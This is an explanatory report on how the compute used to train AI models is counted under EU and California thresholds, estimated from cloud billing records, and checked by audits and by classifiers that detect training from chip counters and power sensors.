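# Metering the compute used to train AI: how accurate it is, and what audits add

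## What is measured, and the ways a measurement can be wrong

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments have written rules under which a developer whose model took more than a stated number of operations to train has extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or assessing the model's dangers. These rules work only if somebody can find out how many operations a training run took. The operator, the party that runs the chips, knows the figure at least roughly and can state it in a declaration. The verifier, the party that checks the declaration, may be a regulator, a treaty body or another state. It has to decide how far to believe the declaration, and can use a meter to help. In this field, a meter is any instrument or record that yields a continuous estimate of compute use, from a cloud company's billing records to a power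 sensor. Verifiers worry most about undeclared compute, which means operations that ran but appear in no declaration.

### Why rules count operations, and where they draw the line

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and few organisations can pay for them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, at a price they call optimistic. A threshold at that level does not affect universities and small firms. Training compute is also a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts, from the planned model design and amount of data. An outsider such as a cloud company can check it without seeing the design or the data. Cutting training compute to stay under a limit generally produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can often lower a benchmark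 score without giving up much.

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a model "with systemic risk", whose provider must evaluate it, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but Article 51 still had the same threshold in September 2026. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers, adds a lower threshold of 10^23, above which a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, will normally count as general-purpose. Providers should estimate their total training compute before the main training run begins, and must notify the Commission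 within two weeks of crossing 10^25 or learning that they will. A firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's main one. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by having its outputs scored), according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of the duties fall only on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to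 Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the same 10^26 threshold. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that level, report how they secured the resulting models and share safety test results. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, records that President Trump revoked the order on entering office.

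### Compute as a proxy for risk

Compute matters in this debate only because it correlates with risk. More compute goes with a lower loss (the model's error in prediction), which goes with more capability, which in turn goes with more risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, concede that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Critics go further. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that thresholds might soon be obsolete, and there are at least three reasons to take this worry seriously.

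One is algorithmic progress. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a result that once took 10^26 operations would take about 6 × 10^24, below even the European threshold.

Another is the work that follows pre-training, the main run on a large body of data. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. But fine-tuning usually took only about 1% of the pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They advised regulators to count pre-training alone, because the rest was small and tedious to re-measure. The EU and California chose to count the later stages too. That now looks like the better choice, because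 the percentages date from 2024 and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

Thresholds based on training compute don't account for inference, the running of a finished model. A model that runs longer on each question can often answer harder ones.

The usual reply is that a threshold need only be a first filter that picks out the few models worth a closer look. Tests of what those models can do then determine which precautions they need. Heim and Koessler argue that duties based on a crude measure should be cheap and reversible, and that expensive duties should wait for a better measure. As precedents, they cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant has passed a certain concentration, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which singles out platforms with at least 45 million monthly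 users.

This reply seems right, but it covers less than its defenders sometimes suggest. It justifies a threshold that triggers a notification and some tests. It doesn't justify a hard ceiling on the size of training runs, such as a treaty might impose, because the count of operations would then decide whether a run was allowed. A ceiling would need its own argument, and probably a more accurate measurement. Even a threshold used as a filter has to be set at a sensible level. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they bring more and smaller developers above it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher European threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by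 the following April tens of models were on course to pass 10^25 operations within months, and that the Commission had still not committed itself to a change.

### Operations, utilisation and precision

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part, such as 1.5 × 2.25. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs these operations, so FLOP and FLOP/s are related in the same way as distance and speed. Nvidia's A100 chip has a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Heim and Koessler calculate that it would execute 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate.

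No chip keeps up its peak rate for a week of training, because it spends part of the time waiting for data or other chips. Utilisation is the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves. An A100 that averages 156 trillion FLOP/s has a utilisation of 50%. At that rate, about 10,600 A100s would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in ten weeks.

Which operations should count? Model FLOP are those that the training algorithm requires, counted once each. For a large language model of the common "dense" kind, in which every parameter (adjustable number) takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), the count is close to

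C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

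Hardware FLOP are the operations that the chips actually execute, and they may outnumber model FLOP. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and compute them again. If a developer recomputes all of them, the forward pass in effect runs twice, and the total rises from six operations per parameter per token to about eight. The Commission's example model would then take 1.0 × 10^23 hardware FLOP, just above the threshold for a general-purpose model, while its model FLOP would stay a quarter below it. The Commission excludes recomputation from its count. This is easy for a developer, who knows the model's design, but harder for a verifier with a counter on the chip, because the counter registers every operation, repeated or not.

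Numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, causes a similar difficulty. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, but Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. A run of 10^24 operations can therefore finish in about half the time with 8-bit numbers. A verifier who estimated the operations from chip-hours and wrongly assumed 16-bit numbers would get about half the true figure.

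### Four kinds of error

Suppose a verifier meters a data centre hourly, and each figure is off by about 10%, sometimes high and sometimes low. This is random error, and it averages out over time. If the errors in different hours are independent, the relative error of the total falls with the square root of the number of hours, from 10% for one hour to 2% for a day and a little under 0.4% for a month of 720 hours. (The absolute error, measured in operations, still grows to about 2.7 hours' worth of work over the month, but more slowly than the total.) However, the errors may not be independent. A sensor that drifts in hot weather may be off in the same direction for weeks, and the errors then cancel much more slowly.

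A constant bias doesn't cancel over time. A verifier who assumes a utilisation of 50% when the chips achieve 40% overstates the compute by a quarter, whether the run lasts an hour or a year. In one of the European Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. With an assumed utilisation of 50%, the estimate is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the lower threshold. At 40% it would be 0.9 × 10^23, just under. The way to correct bias is to calibrate the meter by testing it on a workload of known size.

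Ambiguity is harder to deal with, because different workloads can give the same reading even on a perfect meter. A power sensor accurate to the last watt cannot by itself distinguish a training job from a chatbot service that draws the same power. The legal definition of training compute adds to this ambiguity. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the Commission expects the total to include the compute for all 100. It does not require the compute used for testing the model, for failed experiments, or for training a separate model that scores outputs during reinforcement learning. The chip may perform the same multiplications in all these cases, so even a counter that recorded every operation would not give the statutory figure unless someone also established what the operations were for. Measuring the same workload for longer helps only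 if it brings a different kind of evidence.

The fourth kind of error is deliberate distortion, in which the operator arranges the work or the records so that the reading is too low. It affects the total much as a bias does and does not average out. If it hides a fixed share of the work, the hidden amount grows with every week of observation. But the operator chooses the size of the distortion and may change it after learning how the verifier measures, so calibrating on honest workloads does not protect against it.

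So only random error reliably shrinks with time, and a stated error margin is hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of error it includes. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It asks providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, but it does not divide the 30% among causes. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. This may not matter much for sorting models into classes. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, so 30% was about ten weeks of growth, and they conclude that the exact method of counting is not critical. The margin matters more to a verifier looking for undeclared compute, because 30% of 10^25 is 3 × 10^24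 operations, thirty times the amount at which the Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

### How large an overrun has to be before a meter reveals it

A false alarm occurs when a meter reading flags an honest operator, and a missed detection occurs when it fails to flag a violation. If the verifier raises the alarm threshold, false alarms become rarer but missed detections become more common, so no change to the threshold reduces both for a given meter.

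Elementary statistics gives the size of violation that a meter can be relied on to catch. Let D be the declared compute and x the overrun, that is, the operations beyond the declaration. The meter's error e follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s, so the reading is

R = D + x + e.

The verifier raises an alarm when R exceeds D by more than a margin k. For an honest operator, x is zero, so a false alarm happens whenever e exceeds k. A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so a false-alarm rate of 5% requires k = 1.645s.

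Now take an operator with an overrun of x. The alarm fails if x + e falls short of k, which means that e is lower than k − x. To hold this chance to 5% as well, k − x must lie 1.645 standard deviations below zero. Hence

x = k + 1.645s = 1.645s + 1.645s = 3.29s.

An overrun must therefore be about 3.3 times the meter's standard deviation for the verifier to catch it 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. The verifier catches an overrun of 2 standard deviations about 64% of the time, and one equal to the alarm margin half the time. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% raises the overrun needed for 95% detection from 3.3 to about 4 standard deviations. The 5% rate applies to each test separately, so a verifier who tests an honest operator every month, with independent errors, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

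In the data centre with hourly errors of 10%, a month of readings brings s down to 0.37% of the total, which gives the verifier a 95% chance of detecting an overrun of 1.2%. If the same meter also reads low by 5% of the declared compute, and the verifier doesn't know it, the overrun must reach 6.2% to give the same chance of detection. Further months of readings can bring that figure down towards 5% but never below. If the Commission's 30% margin stands for two standard deviations, which is only one way to read it, s is 15%, and an operator could exceed a declaration by nearly half before the verifier had a 95% chance of noticing.

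An audit is an occasional, resource-intensive check meant to establish what the chips actually did, for instance by inspecting their logs or rerunning a piece of declared work on trusted hardware. A meter needs few enough resources to run all the time, but bias, ambiguity and distortion limit how small an overrun it can reveal. An audit can reveal smaller overruns by finding out what the operations were for. Since a verifier can carry out only a few audits, it makes sense to use the meter's readings to help decide where and when to hold them.

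## Estimating compute from provider and laboratory records

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. To bill correctly, a cloud company must know how many chips each customer rented, of what type and for how long. A verifier can use these figures to estimate how many operations the customer's work took. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, as they already do with banks, which must keep records and verify their customers' identities. The paper's term "compute provider" covers anyone who makes chips available for AI work, including a company such as Meta that runs data centres mainly for its own use.

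### What providers record

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of six providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and held six interviews with commercial providers. They found that providers already have most of the data needed for a rough estimate of compute. Billing records show the type of hardware, the number of machines and how long the customer had them, sometimes to the second. Customers would find these records very hard or impossible to alter.

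Providers also monitor power consumption and the network traffic between machines to spot faults. Some record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Providers normally cannot see the customer's code, data or training settings, because they design their services to prevent it. They therefore know much more about how much hardware was running than about what it was doing.

The network layout helps to show which chip-hours belong to the same training run. Chips in a large run exchange data constantly, so two groups of machines without a fast connection between them are probably not working on the same one. Providers also meter data entering and leaving a cluster, and heavy traffic may mean that machines elsewhere took part. This kind of inference may weaken over time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed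 training to let many data centres work as one.

### From chip-hours to operations

The usual formula is

compute = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Suppose a customer rents 32,768 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Nvidia advertises a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the SXM version, the usual one in large training clusters. That figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero in matrices that follow a certain pattern. Ordinary training does not use this mode. Without it, the peak is 989 trillion for the SXM version and about 756 trillion for the PCIe version, a card that fits ordinary servers. An invoice that lists only "H100" is therefore not enough to determine the peak rate.

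With a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip, the cluster would execute 2.52 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at full utilisation. The total would be 0.76 × 10^26 at 30% utilisation, 1.01 × 10^26 at 40% and 1.26 × 10^26 at 50%. The run crosses California's threshold of 10^26 at 39.7%, so a verifier who knew the chips, the hours and the peak rate exactly might still not know whether the developer had crossed it.

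Published assumptions about utilisation differ enough to put the same 90-day run on opposite sides of the threshold. Heim and colleagues assume 34% in one example, which gives 0.86 × 10^26 operations for the run, while the European Commission's image-model example assumes 50%, which gives 1.26 × 10^26. The estimate also depends heavily on the peak rate. In the 34% example, 60,000 H100s reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, but at a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip they would reach 1.6 × 10^26. The published figure fits a peak of about 630 trillion FLOP/s.

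A provider that measures utilisation can make a better estimate, provided that it measures the share of the chip's peak rate actually achieved. A common reading called "GPU utilisation" instead gives the share of time in which the chip was doing anything. It can be near 100% while the chip achieves 40% of its peak rate. A provider that put that reading into the formula would report 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that took 1.0 × 10^26.

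Billing records are more useful for ruling out a violation than for proving one. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so 10^26 operations take at least 28 million H100-hours with 16-bit numbers, or 14 million with 8-bit numbers. A customer who used fewer than 14 million H100-hours therefore cannot have performed 10^26 operations on them. Using 14 million H100-hours in 90 days would take about 6,500 chips, and few customers of any one provider rent so many. At more ordinary utilisations of 30% to 50%, reaching the threshold with 16-bit numbers takes 56 to 94 million H100-hours. The customer in the example used 70.8 million, so the bill alone cannot show whether it reached the threshold.

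### The error budget

A verifier can know some terms of the formula much better than others. The percentages below for chips and time are illustrative, and the others follow from the figures above.

| Quantity | Typical mistake | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Counting spare or failed chips | Perhaps 2% too high |
| Active seconds | Counting reserved but idle time | Perhaps 5% too high |
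| Utilisation | Assuming 40% when the truth lies between 30% and 50% | From 20% too low to 33% too high |
| Chip version | Assuming the SXM version for a PCIe card | 31% too high |
| Precision | Assuming 16-bit numbers for 8-bit work | Half the true figure |
| Repeated operations | Reading hardware FLOP as model FLOP | A third too high with full recomputation |

Independent errors of modest size combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose that the verifier is unsure of the chip count by 2%, of the active time by 5% and of utilisation by 25%, which is 10 percentage points out of 40. The combined uncertainty is

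√(0.02² + 0.05² + 0.25²) = 0.256,

or about 26%. Perfect records of chips and hours would reduce this only to 25%, so a regulator who wants a better estimate should put nearly all the effort into utilisation. An uncertainty of 26% just fits inside the 30% margin that the European Commission accepts. A wrong guess about precision does not, and it is better to treat it as a question that the developer must answer than as a percentage to add to the others. Since these errors are mostly biases, longer observation doesn't help much.

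Repeated operations always raise a hardware count. If a developer declares 10^25 model FLOP, full recomputation alone brings the hardware count to 1.33 × 10^25. Long runs also fail occasionally, and the developer then has to return to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. If such repeats add another eighth, the chips execute 1.5 × 10^25 operations, 50% more than the developer honestly declared. A verifier who cannot establish the reason has to consider it possible that up to 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold, went into something else.

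This also makes the word "utilisation" ambiguous. With full recomputation, a chip that executes operations at 40% of its peak rate performs the operations that the training algorithm requires at only 30% of that peak. In the H100 example, 1.01 × 10^26 and 0.76 × 10^26 could therefore both be correct for the same run, the first as a count of hardware FLOP and the second as a count of model FLOP. A verifier who takes a utilisation figure from a developer's technical report needs to find out whether it gives hardware FLOP or model FLOP.

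### An audit procedure for chip exports

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, turn the formula into a regulatory procedure called a compute provisioning audit. The audit would check whether a foreign cloud company is complying with a limit on how much compute it sells to certain customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, might one day make such a limit a condition of buying American chips. As of July 2026, US export regulations did not directly cover access to chips through the cloud, although a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would empower BIS to regulate it. Avellar and Grunewald chose mechanisms that could be put in place within about a year, which is why this one relies so heavily on existing records.

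The cloud company first compiles each customer's machine allocation logs and billing or usage records, along with any telemetry it has on utilisation or power. It then applies the chip-hours formula to each customer. If it cannot measure utilisation, it multiplies the billed chip-hours by a default value or infers the compute from power consumption. Next it adds up each customer's jobs for the period and compares the total with the billed chip-hours. Twice a year it reports each customer's total in FLOP, with supporting records, to BIS or an accredited auditor. Because the procedure is fairly intrusive, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it could cover only customers who use more than a set number of chip-hours in a quarter, in jurisdictions with a high risk of prohibited use.

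Comparing the job logs with the bills can reveal work missing from the logs. The customer with 32,768 chips should have a bill for 70.8 million chip-hours. If the logs add up to only 65 million, the other 5.8 million would be enough for 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The customer may have left reserved chips idle, so someone would have to investigate. The comparison doesn't reduce the largest error in the estimate, which comes from utilisation, because logs and bills both record hours, and an hour costs the customer the same at 30% utilisation as at 50%.

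A 90-day run can begin and end within one six-month reporting period, so BIS could punish a breach but would probably learn of it too late to stop it. High compute totals also don't identify every dangerous customer. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute.

A more basic difficulty is that the cloud company carries out all of these steps itself. Despite its name, the procedure is closer to a declaration with supporting documents than to an outside audit of what the chips did. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their mechanisms require some trust in the exporter or chip owner, who could in principle falsify the documents. They rate this mechanism's effectiveness as "medium", and argue that each mechanism places some burden on a violator and that these burdens add up when regulators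 combine several. This argument seems reasonable when the cloud company is indifferent to the result, but it is less convincing when the company would lose its supply of chips by reporting that it had sold too much. An accredited auditor who took the raw logs and did the calculation independently would remove part of the problem, but BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

### Sorting compute by purpose

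A provider needs the chips, the hours and a utilisation figure to total a customer's compute. Sorting that compute by purpose also requires someone to say what each job was for, because billing records don't show this. The European Commission's definition of training compute already requires some sorting, and some newer proposals would require much more. For example, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, would have AI companies devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research, work meant to make models less likely to cause harm.

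Anthropic's experience shows how hard it would be to check such a share. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which presents three public measurements, including how the company allocates compute. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that this estimate relies on best-effort labels for that single week.

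Some compute is hard to classify because a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. Soni reported that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and that the company called its figures conservative for that reason. If Anthropic had counted this compute as safety research, or split it evenly between the two categories, the safety share would have been higher even though the computation was the same.

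Small categories are also very sensitive to labelling mistakes. Suppose 3% of all research compute is mislabelled, all in the same direction. The share of capability research moves only from 94% to 91% or 97%, but the safety share moves from 6% to 9% or 3%. Mistakes of this size could determine whether a laboratory meets a 5% minimum for safety research. The shares also depend on which week is measured, because a large training run that starts or finishes can change every share.

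Ordinary business records do not label individual workloads by purpose. Gan quotes the registration statement that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". From the same filing, he concludes that at most 38% of compute spending in 2025, and 27% in the first half of 2026, went to serving paying customers. The rest, at least 62% and 73%, went to other uses, including research, model development, internal use and free users. Accounts can separate out paying customers because sales are recorded, but no transaction takes place when a researcher moves from a safety experiment to a capability experiment on the same chips.

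The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the classification altogether. Under its proposal, auditors with extensive access to a company would check that the required share of compute went to the designated work, and the company would have to publish all the code and outputs from that compute, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then be giving it away to its competitors, which would discourage false labels. Auditors would still have to confirm that the published work used the compute assigned to it, and the approach suits only research that a company can safely publish. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who would monitor measurements such as the compute allocation and could at least compare the labels with the jobs.

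### Several providers, and operators with their own chips

A provider's total for a customer is an upper limit on the compute used by any single job the customer ran there, but it excludes chips elsewhere. A developer that divides its work equally among four providers has used four times as much compute as any one of them can see. If providers don't share their records, the uncertainty about a customer's total can therefore be a factor as large as the number of providers it uses, far more than the 26% from the error budget.

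Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer who rents 32,768 H100s for three weeks uses only about 0.24 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. But a cluster of that size is suitable for a much larger run, so the provider has a reason to ask whether the customer has done, or plans to do, the rest of the work elsewhere. The rate is less informative if the customer spreads the work over several providers at the same time, because each provider then sees a smaller cluster.

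A threshold for operations per second also has to suit the threshold for total operations. The revoked Executive Order 14110 also required owners to report clusters with fast internal networking and a peak of more than 10^20 operations per second. That peak takes about 101,000 H100s, three times as many as in the example. Yet the example cluster can reach the order's threshold of 10^26 total operations in 90 days. Heim and colleagues noted at the time that the reporting requirement would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also mean questioning more honest customers who rent many chips for a short time.

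Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies share information about their customers' use, as financial institutions do to detect fraud. The companies could then add up a customer's use across providers, but to match the records they would have to verify each customer's identity, including who ultimately owns the firm that signs the contract. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of the information that providers now collect for this purpose. They suggest using the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a firm's owners. Such checks are expensive, but few customers are large enough to need them.

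Some of the largest developers own their chips, but ownership records are a poor guide to how much compute a developer uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research organisation estimates the compute of five leading developers, separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers mainly rent. A verifier who starts from chip sales has to subtract what each owner rents out and add what it rents from others. When a company uses its own chips, there may be no invoice and no second party with a financial interest in a correct count.

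Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal use as to sales, so that a company could not escape them by failing to list itself as a customer. This closes a legal gap, but the company would still be reporting on itself. An inventory of chips gives the verifier a more reliable starting point. BIS already requires data centres with its "Validated End User" status to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, which helps establish how many chips they have, though not how they use them. To track use, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre keep a registry of what its chips did, let a verifier check it, partly by re-running some of the work, and then show that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation.

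Here the verifier can assume the worst case, 100% utilisation, for the unexplained hours instead of estimating it. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations on H100s, the operator would have to leave fewer than 14 million chip-hours unexplained. In a data centre with 100,000 of these chips, that is 6.5% of the hours in a 90-day period. For a limit of 10^25 operations, the allowance falls to 0.65%, or about 14 hours per chip. Ordinary idle time could easily use that up unless the operator can prove the chips were idle.

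## Recognising training from chip counters and electrical sensors

Most compute rules concern training, so a total number of operations doesn't show whether a rule applies. The customer in the previous section could have used the same 70.8 million H100-hours for one large training run, a hundred small ones, or answering users' questions with a finished model. The difference would matter even more under some proposed international agreements, which would restrict large training runs but allow inference.

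Several research groups tried in 2026 to fill this gap with physical measurements. They recorded readings from the chips' own counters or the current the chips drew, then tested whether a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories, could identify which recordings came from training.

### The physical signs of training

Training repeats the same cycle, called a step, many times. The chip's arithmetic units are busy during the forward and backward passes. The optimiser update then adjusts the model's parameters, which mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units sit idle and the current briefly drops. Inference has no backward pass or update. It begins with prefill, an arithmetic-heavy phase in which the model reads the user's prompt, followed by decode, which generates the answer one token at a time and is heavy on memory traffic. Requests of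 different lengths keep joining and leaving the queue, so the load has no fixed rhythm.

Training on many chips adds a stronger sign, a regular swing in power draw. At the end of each step, the chips have to exchange results before any of them can continue, and their power draw falls by about 30% while they do so. The cycle takes about a second, and computing fills 55% to 80% of it. Because the chips all pause together, the swing grows in proportion to their number. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that unrelated fluctuations partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 chips, the swing would be 10,000 times as large as on one chip, and the unrelated fluctuations only 100 times as large. They found that on a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, the cycle changed a power draw of about 370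 watts by only a few watts.

A large training run keeps its chips under steady high load for days or weeks. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) call this a constraint that no operator can remove. But it only applies per token, and a busy enough chatbot service can still draw as much power as a training run, so a verifier has to look at the pattern of the load as well as its level.

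### Counters that the chip reports

Nvidia's chips report their condition through a software library called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of its counters once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Reading the counters doesn't measurably slow the chip, and the readings contain no part of the model or its data.

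The experiment consisted of 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop card to the B200, on machines with up to eight chips. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 runs were inference with language, image and speech models. In the remaining 185, the chips were idle or did other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The classifier was a random forest, in which 400 decision trees vote on each recording. It classified 30-second windows, taken only from runs that were not in its training data.

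The classifier was 98.2% accurate. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well. Rahman and Tajdari also left out each chip model in turn and tested the classifier on it, and accuracy stayed above 99% each time. This second test probably overstates the classifier's accuracy, because many of the same workloads had run on the other eight models.

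The 98.2% would not hold in a data centre that mostly serves a chatbot. More than 60% of the runs in the experiment were training. If only 1% of the windows in a real data centre were training, then out of 100,000 windows the classifier would correctly flag 989 and wrongly flag 3,029, so about three in four flags would be false. The verifier could wait for flags that persist on the same chips. That works if the errors are random, but the classifier would keep flagging a workload that isn't training but happens to resemble it.

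When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on disguises missing from its training data, its accuracy averaged 92.2%, with a worst case of 43%.

### Who controls the reading

Whether these counters can be trusted depends on who is checking whom. A cloud company checking its customers can rely on them, because it runs the software that reads the chip and the customer doesn't. A regulator checking a cloud company, or checking a developer that has its own chips, receives only what the operator's software passes on. If that software reports false values, improving the classifier won't help. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold for an operator that is itself being checked only if the chip protects the counters from tampering, signs them on their way to the verifier and proves that the monitoring software is genuine, all of which requires secure hardware.

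Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, argue that current commercial chips lack such protection, and they tried a method that does not use the counters. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle, checks the answer and times the response on its own clock. A chip busy with something else takes longer. Each kind of puzzle loads a different part of the chip. One requires a search through many hashes (short digests of data), which takes a lot of memory. Another is a long chain of calculations that the chip must do in order. A third consists of large matrix multiplications, which occupy the units that do most of the computation in AI. The team ran the puzzles on Nvidia's T4 and H100 chips while language models were answering questions on the same chip. The chips responded to the puzzles more slowly, and larger models generally slowed them more.

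In a fourth test, the verifier has the operator fill part of the chip's memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable moments within each two-minute period for a calculation that needs all of that data. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was stored elsewhere in the computer. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too large to share the chip with the data, so some of the data had to be moved out, and the verifier could detect this from the delay.

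These tests can show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but not that it is training. Every language model in the experiments was running inference, and Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the tests raise false alarms or miss detections. The tests also burden honest operators, because the first three puzzles run continuously and compete with the chip's real work, while the memory test uses little power but takes up most of an H100's memory. The tests seem best suited to confirming that a supposedly idle chip is idle.

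### Measuring the current that a chip draws

A verifier can use its own sensor to avoid relying on the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cables of a single H200. The coil is a loop that senses the changing magnetic field around a current. It doesn't respond to a constant current, so it shows how the load changes over time but not how much energy is consumed. A verifier therefore couldn't use it alone to estimate the number of operations.

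Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the signal 10 million times a second and collected 930 recordings of five seconds each. The recordings cover 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting and copying data. A random forest first classified the chip's work as AI or non-AI, and then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models outside its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common category. They don't give an overall false-alarm rate.

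The high sampling rate was mostly unnecessary. Nearly all the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95% at a sampling rate 256 times lower. The inference recordings contain only prefill, which is a more serious limitation. The 97% figure therefore doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot service, which spends much of its time generating answers.

In tests, a classifier detected between 48% and 100% of training disguised in ways it had not seen before. With an extra rule, it detected at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

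A classifier of this kind needs examples of what it is looking for, including disguises, and the verifier may not think of every disguise. Scher and Thiergart had described an alternative, in which the verifier records only the permitted work and flags anything that differs from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on an H200, using 23.4 hours of supply current recorded about 200,000 times a second. The operator declares three activities: prefill, decode and idling. An isolation forest then scores how unusual each five-second window is by measuring how easily random divisions of the data separate it from the reference recordings. The verifier flags a window if its score is higher than those of 95% of the windows in a second set of permitted recordings.

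The method flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows. On permitted work from a day that was not in the reference, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, with an alarm when three of five successive windows were flagged, and it raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It also detected at least 99.9% of disguised training, but none of the disguises was adapted to the detector, and Kimpson did not report how much they reduced throughput.

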